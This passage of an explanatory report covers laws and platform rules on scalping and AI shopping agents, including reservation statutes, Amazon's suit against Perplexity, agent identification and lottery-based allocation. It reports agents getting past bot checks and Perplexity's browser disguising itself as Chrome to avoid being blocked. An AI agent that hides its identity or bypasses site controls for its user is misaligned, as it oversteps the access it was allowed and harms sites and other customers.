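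The civil penalty is up to $1,000 a day for each restaurant. The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) calculated that a site listing tables at seven restaurants could owe $7,000 a day. The penalty can be much larger than a site's income from resale. Sellers on Appointment Trader resold as many as 31 reservations in a month at Bungalow, an Indian restaurant in Manhattan, for up to $291 each. Even if all 31 had sold at that price and the site had taken its top commission of 30%, it would have earned about $2,700. The penalty for listing Bungalow every day for a month could reach $30,000.

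The penalties section of the New York State Senate's *Restaurant Reservation Anti-Piracy Act* (2024) originally had a sentence about state agencies bringing proceedings to recover penalties or restitution. The New York State Assembly (2025) took up a bill to amend the section, and the current text no longer has that sentence. The state's attorney general can still sue under a general power to act against businesses that repeatedly break the law.

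### Appointment Trader's plan to test the law with AI

Appointment Trader stopped doing business in New York when the law took effect. At the end of 2024 it had almost 50,000 users and had handled about $7 million in reservation sales. In 2025 its founder, Jonas Frey, planned to return with an AI chatbot. The company removed its restaurant rankings and location pages, which might have counted as advertising or promotion. Customers in most cities could still search for a table at eight, but New York customers would describe what they wanted in a text box, and the site would put them in touch with a "concierge", another user who could supply it.

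Frey argued that Appointment Trader isn't a reservation service, because its users do the listing and selling. This argument seems weak because the statute also covers services that arrange reservations, which Appointment Trader appears to do when it connects a diner with someone who has a table and takes a commission. Frey's claim that the company itself doesn't list or sell anything is somewhat stronger, because the ban covers only listing, advertising, promoting and selling.

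Frey also relied on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law that generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics doubted it would help against a state law that prohibits the business outright. But Section 230 overrides conflicting state laws, so Frey's argument depends largely on whether New York is punishing the site for its users' posts or for its own part in a sale.

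A ruling on holiday rentals suggests that Section 230 probably wouldn't protect Frey over sales. Santa Monica, California, had barred websites from processing bookings for homes that weren't on its register. In *HomeAway.com v. City of Santa Monica* (2019), a federal appeals court held that Section 230 didn't protect the sites, because the city was regulating bookings and not what users posted. Courts in New York don't have to follow that ruling, but its reasoning could apply to Appointment Trader, which also makes its money from transactions.

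The chatbot might even weaken the defence. Section 230 protects a site from liability for information that somebody else provides, such as a user's listing that reads "Bungalow, Friday at eight, $200". But if the chatbot recommends Bungalow and tells the customer how to get in, the company arguably provided that information itself.

### Are personal agents covered?

New York's statute on restaurant reservation services doesn't mention bots, speed or monitoring. Jackson had thought the state already regulated services that use bots to book sought-after tables, and asked in October 2026 whether AI reservation apps were legal there.

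An agent such as Muse fits the definition of a reservation service fairly well, because it is an internet service that arranges reservations for customers. Resy's channel in ChatGPT is probably exempt because Resy has agreements with the restaurants. An agent that logs in to its user's Resy account has no such agreement, so its legality depends on whether it lists, advertises, promotes or sells reservations.

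Booking a table for a user isn't obviously any of these. If the user pays $20 a month for help with email, travel and restaurant bookings, the company is selling an assistant rather than a reservation. A company that charges $50 each time it books someone a table at 4 Charles Prime Rib is much closer to selling the reservation. One that promises "tables at Carbone" in its advertisements may be promoting reservations even if it charges nothing.

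Read literally, the law might treat an agent that answers "Where can I eat on Friday?" with five restaurants and their free tables as listing reservations without permission, but not one that checks a single restaurant 200 times an hour and then silently books a table. A court would probably try to avoid this odd result by reading "list" to mean offering tables for sale to the public, since the legislature was worried about a black market. But developers can't be sure until a court rules or the legislature clarifies the wording.

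The law also does not forbid hoarding. A diner whose agent holds four tables for Friday and cancels three at the last minute hasn't listed or sold anything. The restaurants can charge a fee or close the diner's account, but they have to detect the hoarding themselves.

### Other states and other goods

Several states have followed New York. Restaurant Business' *Florida cracks down on restaurant reservation black market* reports that Florida was the second to pass such a law. Florida's law may be broader than New York's. According to the summary in FastDemocracy's *Third-party Reservation Platforms* (2025), it bars unauthorised platforms from listing, advertising, promoting, selling or otherwise enabling a reservation. An agent that books a table for its user enables a reservation, so if it counts as a platform, it could break Florida's law without breaking New York's.

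Illinois passed its law in August 2025 (Illinois General Assembly, *HB2456*, 2025). Plural's *Restaurant Reservation Piracy* (2025) describes a prohibition almost identical to New York's. New Jersey followed in May 2026, shortly before the World Cup, with fines of up to $500 per violation (Redmond, *New NJ law targets restaurant reservation scalping*, 2026). Resy has written to legislators in New York, California, Florida and Illinois in support of these laws. The laws protect restaurants, but they also protect authorised booking sites from competitors.

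Neither the BOTS Act nor the reservation laws cover someone who uses a bot to buy 50 pairs of sneakers. Members of Congress have repeatedly proposed a Stopping Grinch Bots Act to extend similar rules to retail goods. The 2021 version would have banned bypassing a shop's purchase controls, but it didn't pass. The bill wouldn't have stopped a million customers' agents from each buying one toy and selling out the shops' stock in a minute.

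### Limiting the resale price

Governments can also regulate resale, which is what makes scalping profitable. If a ticket costs $80 and the law forbids anyone to resell it for more, a broker gains nothing from acquiring 1,000 of them, whether with bots, agents or students. Officials can enforce this rule by comparing the resale price with the original price, without having to prove how the broker got the tickets.

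In November 2025, the UK government announced a plan to ban reselling tickets to live events for more than the original price plus unavoidable fees. The plan would also stop anyone from reselling more tickets than they could have bought in the original sale. Resale sites would have to enforce the rules or risk fines of up to 10% of their worldwide turnover. The government estimated that fans would save about £112 million a year. The plan needed an Act of Parliament, and the announcement gave no start date.

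Britain already had a narrower law on bots. The Breaching of Limits on Ticket Sales Regulations 2018 make it a crime to use software to buy more tickets than the seller allows, if the aim is financial gain. A father whose agent buys 16 tickets for a family party wouldn't commit this crime, but the American BOTS Act has no exception for people who buy without seeking financial gain.

Ireland has banned ticket resale above the original price since July 2021. The ban applies to events and venues that the government has designated, usually at the organiser's request, and venues must hold at least 1,000 people. Offenders can be fined up to €100,000 or jailed for up to two years.

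The evidence on whether such laws help fans is limited. Viagogo, a resale site that would lose business under a cap, said in response to the British plan that fraud was nearly four times as common in Ireland and Australia as in the UK, because price caps push people towards unregulated sellers. This comparison can't show that the caps caused the fraud, since people in Ireland and Australia may have reported more of it before the caps too. But caps could plausibly have this effect. If fans would pay $200 for a ticket capped at $80, some will look for one on social media, where it is harder to get their money back.

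Live Nation's figures for Billie Eilish's tour suggest that a limit on resale prices can greatly reduce professional resale. A study comparing fraud, prices and the share of fans buying directly in Ireland before and after 2021 would provide better evidence of the law's effects.

Sellers will also look for ways around a price cap. A broker could sell the ticket for $80 but require the buyer to buy a $120 poster with it. Officials can ban such packages, but they then have to judge what a poster is worth, which is harder than comparing two ticket prices.

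In the United States, Maine passed a law in 2025 that caps ticket resale prices at 10% above the original price. Massachusetts Governor Maura Healey has announced a bill to cap resale prices for concert tickets, according to Law360's *Mass. Anti-Scalping Bill Aims To Rein In Resale Ticket Costs*.

Neither a resale cap nor the BOTS Act stops fans from using agents to buy tickets for concerts they attend themselves, as long as the agents keep to the ticket limit and wait in the queue. The table applies the American laws to this and other cases.

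| Conduct | Legal position in the US | Harm if many people do it |
|---|---|---|
| A broker uses false identities to exceed a ticket limit | The BOTS Act forbids it if the broker gets round the seller's controls | Fans lose tickets to resellers |
| A fan's agent gets past a bot check and buys two tickets | Probably illegal if the check protects a posted limit or queue | People without such agents fall behind in the queue |
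| One person uses relatives' accounts to exceed a ticket limit | May violate the BOTS Act, depending on the controls | Ticket limits stop working |
| 100,000 fans' agents each try to buy two tickets within the rules | Lawful | The site may crash, and people without agents miss out |
| A website sells restaurant tables without permission | Illegal in New York and several other states | Diners pay resellers, and unsold tables stay empty |
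| An agent checks for a table 200 times an hour | Usually a matter for the site's terms | Sites bear the cost, and slower diners miss out |
| A diner holds four tables and cancels three late | Usually lawful, though fees or bans may follow | Restaurants lose money on empty tables |
| Shoppers' agents buy one scarce toy each | Lawful | Shops sell out before other people can try |
| People send long, truthful appeals written with AI | Generally lawful | Public offices and courts fall behind |

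## Can platforms admit customers' agents and keep scalpers out?

The law leaves many of these cases open, so ticket sellers and booking sites settle most of them with their own rules. Suppose a ticket site could tell people from machines perfectly and banned all machines. It would turn away an agent buying two seats for a nurse, but admit 40 people whom a broker had hired to buy eight tickets each for resale.

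Blocking automated visitors worked better when few customers used them. According to Pattison and colleagues, sites could usually recognise such visitors by signs such as their internet address or an inhuman rate of requests. Now an agent can work inside its user's browser, logged in to the user's account. A customer's agent and a broker's may run on the same model and fill in the same form at the same speed. Wind suggested that what matters is whom they are buying for and how much that person already holds. A site can't learn either from the way a visitor types or scrolls.

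### Finding out who is behind an agent

A digital signature can show a site which company's agent it is dealing with. The company keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public key. Its agent signs each request with the secret key, and the site checks the signature with the public key. Nobody can produce a valid signature without the secret key.

A large developer can easily sign its agent's requests. This may be harder for someone who built an agent at home, because sites have no reason to recognise that person's key. A signature also doesn't identify the customer. If a million people use the same assistant, their requests all carry the same company's signature, whether they want two seats or 2,000.

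A site can connect an agent to a customer by letting the customer log in and approve a list of things the agent may do. The site then gives the agent a code that permits only those things, so the agent never needs the password. The code might let the agent book one table but not change the payment card, and the customer can cancel it at any time. This method uses a standard called OAuth, which many people have used to let one app see a calendar kept in another. Pattison and colleagues suggest extending it to agents. The site would then know which account an agent serves, but one broker may still own 1,300 accounts.

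To find that out, a site has to check the person as well as the account, for example by asking for a passport, a tax number or confirmation from a bank. These checks exclude people without the right documents, create records that thieves may steal, and wrongly reject some real customers.

A site can enforce a limit of four tickets without knowing a buyer's name, though, as long as it can recognise the same person coming back for a fifth. A bank that has already checked a fan's identity could supply a code that stays the same for that fan throughout one sale and is different in every other sale. The site could then count the fan's tickets without learning who they are or what else they attend. Pattison and colleagues suggest something similar for content that people may view anonymously, where an agent would prove that someone had authorised it without naming that person.

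Once a site can recognise people, a limit per person is easy to enforce and applies equally to agents, scripts and people who click by hand. REPS would have had one account for the Beyoncé concert instead of its alleged 1,300, and at most eight tickets instead of 7,624. Delegated logins would also help the father who wants 16 tickets for a family party. Three relatives could each authorise his agent to buy four, and the site would have a record that they had agreed. But a broker can still pay real people to buy tickets under their own names. Real people cost more than invented customers because each has only one account and could lose it.

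Ticketmaster began moving in this direction in October 2025. In a letter to two US senators, Live Nation (2025) acknowledged that Ticketmaster had let brokers hold several accounts, and announced a limit of one per person or company. It also said that anyone reselling on Ticketmaster's marketplace would have to supply a unique taxpayer number. Live Nation puts Ticketmaster's share of concert ticket resale at less than 20%, so most resellers could avoid the taxpayer check by selling elsewhere, and Ticketmaster would have to catch them when they bought the tickets. It plans to use AI to identify suspicious accounts and make their holders prove that they are fans, which will inevitably inconvenience some genuine fans.

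Restaurants face an extra difficulty because diners can spread their bookings over several sites. Resy and OpenTable could catch someone holding four tables for the same evening if they shared their records, but each would then learn where the other's customers eat.

### What Resy and Ticketmaster allow

Resy bans bots and suspended the diner whose agent checked for a table 200 times an hour, but it also lets people book through ChatGPT. A user who asks for sushi for four tonight gets a list of restaurants with the available tables under each. According to Resy, the user then picks a time, enters their details and confirms the booking without leaving the conversation.

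These policies are compatible. In the ChatGPT channel, Resy knows which company is sending the requests, can agree on a request rate with it, and can close the channel if something goes wrong. A person also chooses and confirms each table, which keeps bookings to a human pace. In Claude, Anthropic's assistant, users can see which tables are free but have to book on Resy's own site or app.

Resy presents both channels as ways to bring restaurants more diners. They suit people who haven't decided where to eat and restaurants with tables to fill. Someone who wants a table at 4 Charles Prime Rib needs an agent that keeps checking for openings after the conversation ends. The ChatGPT service, as Resy describes it, doesn't include this. Resy's "Notify" alerts tell diners when a table opens but don't book it, so keen diners still have a reason to use unauthorised agents.

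Resy could narrow that gap by messaging approved agents when a table opens. One message would replace thousands of checks a day. But if 1,000 agents received it at once, the fastest would get the table, so Resy would also need another way to choose among them.

Ticketmaster keeps AI assistants further from the sale. Its ChatGPT app, announced in April 2026, lets fans find events and compare seats and prices, but they have to buy on Ticketmaster's own marketplace, where its queues, ticket limits and account checks apply. Music Business Worldwide's *Ticketmaster launches app within ChatGPT, bringing event discovery to OpenAI's chatbot* notes that SeatGeek, a rival ticket seller, had launched its own ChatGPT integration in late March.

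| Approved channel | What the assistant can do | Where the customer buys or books |
|---|---|---|
| Resy in ChatGPT | Suggest restaurants and show free tables | In ChatGPT |
| Resy in Claude | Suggest restaurants and show free tables | On Resy's site or app |
| Ticketmaster in ChatGPT | Find events and compare seats and prices | On Ticketmaster's site |

Ticketmaster's arrangement makes sense for a company worried about scalpers, since an assistant that can only browse can't buy up the tickets. But scalping may not be the only reason for it. OpenAI says in *Powering product discovery in ChatGPT* that the first version of its own checkout wasn't flexible enough, so it is letting merchants use their own. Ticketmaster also presents the app as marketing, alongside a trial of paid ads in ChatGPT.

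Live Nation wants Congress to amend the BOTS Act to ban ticket brokers from using any automated software to buy tickets, whether or not they bypass a security measure. As worded in the letter, the ban wouldn't cover a fan whose agent buys two seats. Ticketmaster would still need to know which buyers are brokers.

### Can a user's permission override a site's refusal?

Approved channels don't help a customer if the site refuses to admit the agent they chose. The main American lawsuit over this conflict is Amazon's case against Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop for its user. The case concerns ordinary shopping, not scarce goods, but a ticket seller could face the same question.

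In October 2025, Amazon (2025) demanded that Perplexity stop disguising its Comet browser as Google Chrome, identify its agents openly, and respect Amazon's decisions about what agents may do in its store. An agent that identifies itself is easy to block, so a developer who expects a store to refuse its agents has a reason not to identify them.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. It compared Perplexity to a trespasser who used "code rather than a lockpick" (Insurance Journal, 2025). Perplexity had called Amazon's legal threat bullying. It also argued that Amazon wanted to suppress a rival product that undermined Amazon's advertising and upselling (Jones Day, *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform*, 2026).

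Amazon won at first, when Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity on 9 March 2026 to keep its agents off Amazon's systems and destroy the data they had collected there. She found strong evidence that Perplexity was entering customers' accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", and in her view the customer's permission wasn't enough. The appeals court suspended the order while it considered the case, then cancelled it on 4 August.

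The appeals court's decision depended on how the assistant works. Comet runs on the user's computer. When the user asks it to find something on Amazon, the assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. Only the user's computer contacts Amazon. Judge Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, wrote for the court that the hacking law applies to a person who accesses a computer and that the assistant is a tool, so it was the user, not Perplexity, who accessed Amazon. The court also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make customers criminals just for asking an assistant to shop.

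The court did not decide whether a user's permission outweighs a site's refusal, because it found that Perplexity probably hadn't accessed Amazon's computers. The same court's older ruling in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) is less favourable to agents. The court held a company liable for continuing to send messages through Facebook after Facebook had told it to stop, even though Facebook's users had agreed. Smith treated that case as different partly because the court had assumed, without discussion, that the company had accessed Facebook's computers. An agent that runs on its developer's servers and contacts a shop from there might look more like Power Ventures than like Comet.

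Smith wrote in a footnote that the decision doesn't affect Amazon's ability to regulate access through its terms of service. The ruling therefore gives customers no right to use an agent, and a site may still block one, close the customer's account or sue for breach of contract.

Amazon soon turned to those powers. On 10 September, the appeals court left its ruling in place despite a further request from Amazon (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law, according to Constantin (*Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). Amazon had also just begun blocking Meta's Muse, telling Muse users that an unauthorised agent broke the conditions they had accepted.

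Amazon objects that Meta's Muse agent doesn't identify itself and seems to store customers' login details. Meta says the agent can use passwords without seeing them. Signatures and delegated logins could settle both complaints. But Amazon also wants the final say on whether agents may shop in its store, and Meta declined its request to remove Amazon from Muse.

A ticket seller whose site crashed under a flood of requests might have more concrete evidence of harm than Amazon did. Amazon argued that Perplexity's assistant might not choose the best price or delivery method for a customer, and the appeals court found this weak. The ticket seller might also sue for trespass to chattels, a legal claim for interfering with someone's property. Pattison and colleagues cite a 2000 case in which eBay stopped a company whose software produced about 1.5% of the site's daily traffic. A later California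 decision required damage or impairment to the computers, which is harder to prove against one fan whose agent sent a few hundred requests.

### Platforms' own reasons for blocking agents

Amazon's security concerns may be genuine, but it launched its own AI agents in 2025, so it gains if customers can't use other companies' agents. Constantin also reports that Amazon has complained that outside agents bypass the personalised features of its shopping pages, though a customer may be glad to avoid those features.

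An approved channel can have a similar effect. Resy has connected its tables to ChatGPT and Claude, which already have huge numbers of users. A small developer with a better restaurant agent has less to offer Resy, and without access it can't attract the users who would make a deal worthwhile. Resy also isn't neutral about who gets scarce tables, because its owner, American Express, gives holders of some of its cards special access to restaurants.

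The FTC's 2025 suit against Live Nation and Ticketmaster concerns another conflict of interest, the fees Ticketmaster earns when brokers resell tickets. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sues Live Nation and Ticketmaster for Deceptive Pricing Tactics* reports that the agency also points to TradeDesk, software that let brokers manage tickets from many Ticketmaster accounts in one place. According to Houghton, the FTC alleges that executives deliberately avoided stronger measures against bots.

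Live Nation denies relaxing ticket limits for money. It argues that doing so would make no economic sense, because resale brings in only about 3% of its revenue and it depends far more on artists and fans. But the FTC counts $3.7 billion in resale fees over six years, or more than $600 million a year. That could be worth protecting even for a company of Live Nation's size, especially if the fees cost little to collect.

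Live Nation also disputes the FTC's reading of the executive's email about turning a blind eye to brokers. It says the executive was complaining about a wall between its ticketing and resale businesses, which it had built to comply with antitrust law. The wall prevented resale staff from seeing which tickets had been bought properly. If that is right, the email doesn't show that the company chose to help brokers, though they still benefited from the wall. Live Nation has since said it is withdrawing TradeDesk's functions for concerts.

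Now that the judge has refused to dismiss the suit, the FTC can obtain Ticketmaster's internal records, which may show whether the company rejected defences against scalpers to avoid losing fees. Ticketmaster calls the suit misguided and expects to win.

Customers can't easily punish a ticket seller for blocking their agents. If a shop blocks an agent, the customer can often buy the same toaster elsewhere, but the original tickets for a concert usually come from one seller. In a separate case brought by US states, a jury found in April 2026 that Ticketmaster had illegally monopolised ticketing for major concert venues. Houghton reports that Live Nation has asked the judge to overturn the verdict. If the verdict stands, the states will seek to separate Ticketmaster from Live Nation at a hearing that could begin in February 2027.

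### Customers who need an agent

Blocking agents can also shut out people who can't easily use a site without one. A blind person may struggle with a seating map that is only an image, and someone who can't use a mouse may run out of time at the checkout. An agent could choose the seats and complete the checkout from a spoken request. The World Wide Web Consortium, which develops web standards, has long warned that puzzles meant to stop bots also stop people with disabilities. Software that looks for unusual mouse movements can also block people who control a computer by voice, since they don't move a mouse in the usual way.

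Pattison and colleagues point out that the law has long protected screen readers, programs that read web pages aloud. A screen reader changes how a customer receives a page, while an agent can also choose and buy. But someone who can't complete the purchase alone may need that help.

A site could ban agents but exempt disabled customers. Those customers would then have to prove their disability to a ticket company before buying a ticket, and people with a broken arm or an undiagnosed condition might not qualify. A limit of four tickets per person needs no such exemption, because it doesn't depend on how anyone places the order.

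### Making sites justify their restrictions

Pattison and colleagues propose three principles for deciding when a site may refuse an agent. Delegation would normally let people use an authorised agent wherever they may go themselves, within the same limits. Transparency would require agents to identify themselves and whoever authorised them, and sites to publish what they block and why. Proportional restriction would allow a site to limit agents only in response to a concrete risk. The limit would be acceptable only if it was suited to reducing that risk, no milder measure would work as well, and the benefits justified the drawbacks.

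They accept restrictions based on server load, fraud, safety, other people's privacy, or conduct that would be illegal for the user. They reject restrictions meant to protect a site from competition or lock in its customers' data, and they doubt that lost advertising revenue would justify one.

The proposal has no example involving scarce goods, but a ticket sale would test it. Suppose an arena has 10,000 seats and 20,000 fans want two each. Half of them try by hand and make 30 requests each. The other half send agents, and each agent makes 20 times as many requests, a ratio that platforms have reported to Pattison and colleagues. The site receives 6.3 million requests, compared with 600,000 if everyone tried by hand.

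The arena is clearly entitled to respond. Banning agents would fail the test of necessity, because a cap of 30 requests per account would bring the total back to 600,000 and still let everyone take part. The cap also fits the delegation principle, since it limits an agent to roughly what its user could have done.

But the cap only protects the servers. The arena has seats for 5,000 pairs of fans, and 10,000 agents are trying to buy them. If the agents are faster than people and the arena sells in order of arrival, their users get every seat even though the site runs perfectly. Pattison and colleagues don't include fairness to people without agents among the accepted reasons for a restriction, but they don't present their list as complete. They would also allow exceptional protection for some online spaces meant for people, such as support groups. An arena could argue that its queue is one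 of these spaces, but it would have to show that no milder measure would work. That would be difficult if drawing lots could remove the agents' advantage.

| Arena's rule | Likely result under the proposal |
|---|---|
| No agents at all | Fails if a milder rule would protect the site and the queue |
| No agents that hide what they are | Passes, because agents must identify themselves |
| At most 30 requests per account | Passes as protection for the servers |
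| At most four tickets per person | Passes, because it binds people and agents equally |
| Only the arena's own assistant | Fails if the aim is to keep out rivals |
| Secretly slowing other agents down | Fails, because sites must disclose restrictions |

Pattison and colleagues defend delegation by arguing that a site loses little by admitting an agent, since the software would never have been a paying customer. That is true of an article that any number of people can read. But arena tickets are limited, so the loss falls on fans further back in the queue, who have no part in the agreement between the user and the site.

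If agents had to prove whom they served, an arena could apply one ticket limit to all 1,000 agents working for the same broker. But it still couldn't tell from a fan's verified identity whether they planned to resell the four tickets they were buying.

American law doesn't require sites to follow these principles. Pattison and colleagues think the FTC could treat a site as deceptive if it advertises open access while secretly blocking agents. They are less hopeful about antitrust law, because US courts generally don't make companies help their competitors. They favour legislation, starting with common standards for identifying agents and a duty to disclose restrictions. Senator Mark Warner released a discussion draft of an AI AGENT Act on 29 June 2026.

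Advance disclosure is particularly important for ticket sales because tickets can sell out in minutes. If the arena wrongly blocks a fan's agent at noon and sells out by five past, a successful complaint months later won't get the fan into the concert. Requiring the arena to publish its rules a week before the sale would give the fan time to find an agent that complies or plan to buy the ticket themselves.

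## Can a different way of allocating goods remove the agents' advantage?

An agent's speed helps its user only if the seller serves whoever arrives first. Suppose the restaurant with 100 tables and 1,000 hopeful diners takes requests from noon until six and then draws 100 names. An agent that applies one second after noon has the same one-in-ten chance as a person who applies at half past five. Nobody gains by paying for a faster agent or by sending 200 requests an hour.

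Agents would still enter people who would never have remembered to apply. If 9,000 more people enter this way, each person's chance falls from 10% to 1%. But if an entry costs a cent, all 10,000 people spend $100 in total, a small part of the $5,000 surplus.

### A daily draw for appointments

The best-tested proposal of this kind was a response to scalping at German consulates. In 2014, many Syrian refugees in Beirut wanted visas to study in Germany or join relatives there. Appointments at the consulate disappeared almost as soon as they opened, yet many of the people who had supposedly booked them never came. According to *How to Avoid Black Markets for Appointments With Online Booking Systems* (Hakimov, Heller and colleagues, 2019), scalpers were charging up to $500 for appointments that the German consulates in Beirut, Tehran and Shanghai offered for free.

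The consulates checked identities, so a scalper couldn't hand a customer a booking in somebody else's name. Scalpers got around this by booking appointments under false names. When a customer paid, the scalper cancelled a false booking and rebooked the slot in the customer's name before anyone else could take it. The German Foreign Office tried waiting before it reopened cancelled appointments, but the scalpers' software still detected them first. The office also added appointments, gave some out by email and outsourced part of the service, but the scalpers stayed in business.

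Hakimov and colleagues propose what the American Economic Association's *Black market for appointments* (2021) calls a batch system:

1. The office collects applications for a fixed period, such as a day. Each application carries the applicant's name and identity details, and each person may apply once.
2. In the evening, everyone gets an appointment if there are enough. If there aren't, the office draws names at random.
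3. When someone cancels, the office adds the appointment to the next day's draw.
4. At the appointment, staff check that the visitor is the person named in the booking.

Suppose a lottery allocates 100 appointments among 200 real applicants and 9,800 fake ones entered by a scalper. The scalper wins about 98 appointments but can't sell them, because cancelling one sends it to the next day's draw, where the customer may not win it. The scalper could enter the customer's real name instead, but that gives the customer the same chance as applying for free.

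The system needs both the draw and the delay in reissuing cancelled appointments. The delay stops scalpers from switching the name on a booking, but if appointments were still first come, first served, scalpers could take orders in advance and use their speed to book in their customers' real names. If the office held a draw but let winners change the name on a booking, scalpers could enter many false names and sell the appointments they won.

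A scalper who makes no profit can still do damage, because 98 appointments in this example would go to people who don't exist. Hakimov and colleagues consider a scalper who floods the draw with false applications whenever nobody buys, so that applicants learn to pay. They suggest that a small refundable deposit for each application would make this threat too expensive. At $5 each, the deposits for 9,800 false applications would total $49,000.

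### The experiment

Hakimov and colleagues tested the system on 240 people in Berlin, in groups of six. One person in each group played the scalper. Either three or five of the others each wanted one of four appointments, which were worth between 50 and 100 points to them. A scalper paid 150 points to enter the market and then set a price. Each group played 40 rounds and switched between the two systems every ten rounds. The table shows results from the last five rounds of each combination. The gains are adjusted because, when five people apply for the four appointments, one must go without.

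| System | People seeking four appointments | Scalpers who entered | Scalper's average profit, in points | Applicant's average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 5 | 79% | 23 | 37 |
| Batch | 5 | 20.5% | −23 | 69 |
| First come, first served | 3 | 47% | about −20 | 55 |
| Batch | 3 | 7.5% | −10 | 74 |

When appointments were scarce, the batch system turned scalpers' profits into losses and nearly doubled applicants' gains. Most scalpers came back when the groups returned to first come, first served, so experience alone doesn't explain the fall in scalping.

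Some players still tried to block the draws. When five people wanted appointments and a scalper entered, the scalper submitted ten or more applications in 41% of cases. About a tenth of the appointments went unfilled under either system when demand was high.

A draw also ignores how much people want an appointment, whereas a scalper's price keeps out those who want it least. This made little difference in rounds where five people applied and all four appointments were filled, because only one person missed out. It would matter more if 1,000 people were competing for 100 tables.

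None of the applicants in the experiment had their own agents. In the first-come rounds, a scalper could always book before everyone else, but that would be less certain if every applicant had a fast agent. The draw should still help in that case, because it also ends the race between applicants.

### Inviting people a few at a time

A daily draw is too slow for a restaurant table that comes free two hours before dinner. *No Screening is More Efficient with Multiple Objects* (2024) describes another arrangement, which it calls "register-invite-book". People register once, and the organiser ranks them by priority and then by lot. The organiser then invites one small batch at a time to book, so someone who responds quickly gets ahead only of others in the same batch.

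British Columbia and Singapore used similar systems for Covid-19 vaccinations. Residents registered and later received an invitation to book. According to an account from Singapore cited in the paper, separating registration from booking prevented surges on the booking site. People also didn't have to come back each time new appointments appeared, a chore that many now give to agents.

Resy could use this method for cancelled tables. It could offer the table to one randomly chosen diner and allow ten minutes for a reply, instead of alerting 1,000 diners at once. An agent would still help someone who was in a meeting when the message came. A longer deadline would reduce that advantage, but even with a ten-minute deadline, the table would stay unbooked for an hour if six diners in a row didn't reply.

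### Raye's 1.8 million sign-ups

Touts can overwhelm a draw by submitting large numbers of entries. This weakness showed up on a large scale in October 2026, when the British singer Raye invited fans to register for a presale at the Royal Albert Hall in London. The hall has 5,000 seats, and the list reached 1.8 million sign-ups, according to kmfm's *Raye says Royal Albert Hall gig sign-up was 'overwhelmed' by ticket touts*. If the organisers had drawn single seats from that list, each entry would have had one chance in 360.

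Raye blamed scalpers for "hundreds of thousands" of fake registrations, while the report says that most of the sign-ups were bots, which would mean more than 900,000. Neither explains how anyone counted them. Raye also called them "AI bots", but an ordinary script can fill in a sign-up form. If exactly half of the entries were fake, the 900,000 real people would each have had only a one-in-180 chance without the bots, so most of the disappointment would have come from the size of the hall.

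Raye cancelled the presale, and the organisers didn't hold a draw. Raye said that the team would review the list by hand and pick out people who seemed to be real fans. Reading the whole list at ten seconds per entry would take 5,000 hours, and the show was ten days away, so the team presumably had to narrow the list down first. Choosing people this way also favours those with a visible history as fans over new fans, and a scalper could use agents to give fake fans a plausible history.

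Suppose 200,000 real fans enter a draw for 5,000 seats and a scalper adds 100,000 false entries. The scalper gets about a third of the seats, or 1,667. Each real fan's chance falls from one in 40 to one in 60.

A draw makes each false identity less valuable. If a seat resells at a profit of $100, an entry with a one-in-60 chance is worth about $1.67. REPS's accounts in the Beyoncé case allegedly brought in about $640 each. An identity check that costs a scalper $5 per entry would therefore make false entries in this draw unprofitable, but it wouldn't have stopped REPS. An email check probably wouldn't work in either case, because email addresses cost almost nothing.

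A draw must therefore allow only one entry per person, which a site can enforce with a code from a bank or a similar check. But real people can enter just to resell. An entry worth $1.67 hardly justifies five minutes of a person's time, but it does justify spending a cent on having an agent enter. If everyone's agent entered every draw where resale was profitable, millions of people with no interest in Raye would be competing with her fans. To prevent this, the organisers would also have to limit resale.

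### Comparing the alternatives

Sellers can also use prices, named tickets, fees or priority rules. Each stops a different kind of conduct, and some work only when combined.

| Method | What it mainly stops | Who loses | What an agent can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw with one entry per person | Racing and constant checking | Keen people who would have come early | Enter every draw |
| Auction | Buying to resell | People with less money | Predict prices and bid |
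| Named tickets | Sale to another person | People without identity papers, and fans who change their plans | Buy in a customer's real name |
| Deposits and cancellation fees | Spare bookings | People with unpredictable lives or little cash | Cancel just before a fee applies |
| Priority for local people | Competition from outside | Visitors | Find places where its user qualifies |
| Priority for past losers | Long runs of bad luck | Newcomers | Enter early to build up losses |

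### Auctions

An auction removes the gap between the original price and the resale price. If a hall auctions its 1,000 seats and they sell for about $200 each, which is also their resale price, a broker gains nothing by buying them.

Ticketmaster auctioned event tickets in the mid-2000s. Budish and Bhave (2023), in *Primary-Market Auctions for Event Tickets*, compared the results with resale prices on eBay. On average, the auctions nearly eliminated the profit available to resellers and roughly doubled performers' revenue from the tickets, but they did not catch on.

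People who can't afford $200 would lose out. A hall could help them by auctioning only 200 seats and holding a draw for the other 800. The auction would bring in about $24,000 more than selling those 200 seats at $80, enough to cut the price of the other 800 to $50. But cheaper seats would make false entries in the draw more valuable, so the hall would need stricter identity checks.

An auction can favor agents if winners pay what they bid, because an agent that predicts other people's bids well can save its user money. *Increasing Ticketing Allocative Efficiency Using Marginal Price Auction Theory* (2023) proposes charging all ticket winners the same price, set at the margin between winning and losing bids, and settling ties by a draw. A fan can then bid the most they would pay, so a cleverer agent adds little.

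### Named tickets

Putting a name on a ticket stops resale only if someone checks the name at the door. The American Economic Association says the batch system probably won't work for major concerts and sports events, where checking everyone's identity would be too burdensome. If each check adds ten seconds, a full 5,000-seat hall needs about 14 extra hours of work, or 42 minutes for 20 staff. A full 60,000-seat stadium needs about 167 hours. A venue could reduce the work by checking one person in each group, but then a broker could sell the rest of the group's seats to strangers.

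Fans who fall ill need a way to return their tickets. If the seller refunds them and puts the seats into another draw, the fans lose nothing and agents can't profit by watching for returns.

Speed can still help when tickets are issued in the holder's name, because a service could collect customers' names before a first-come sale and send its agents to buy for them. In a draw with one entry per person, the service could only save customers from having to remember to enter.

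### Deposits and cancellation fees

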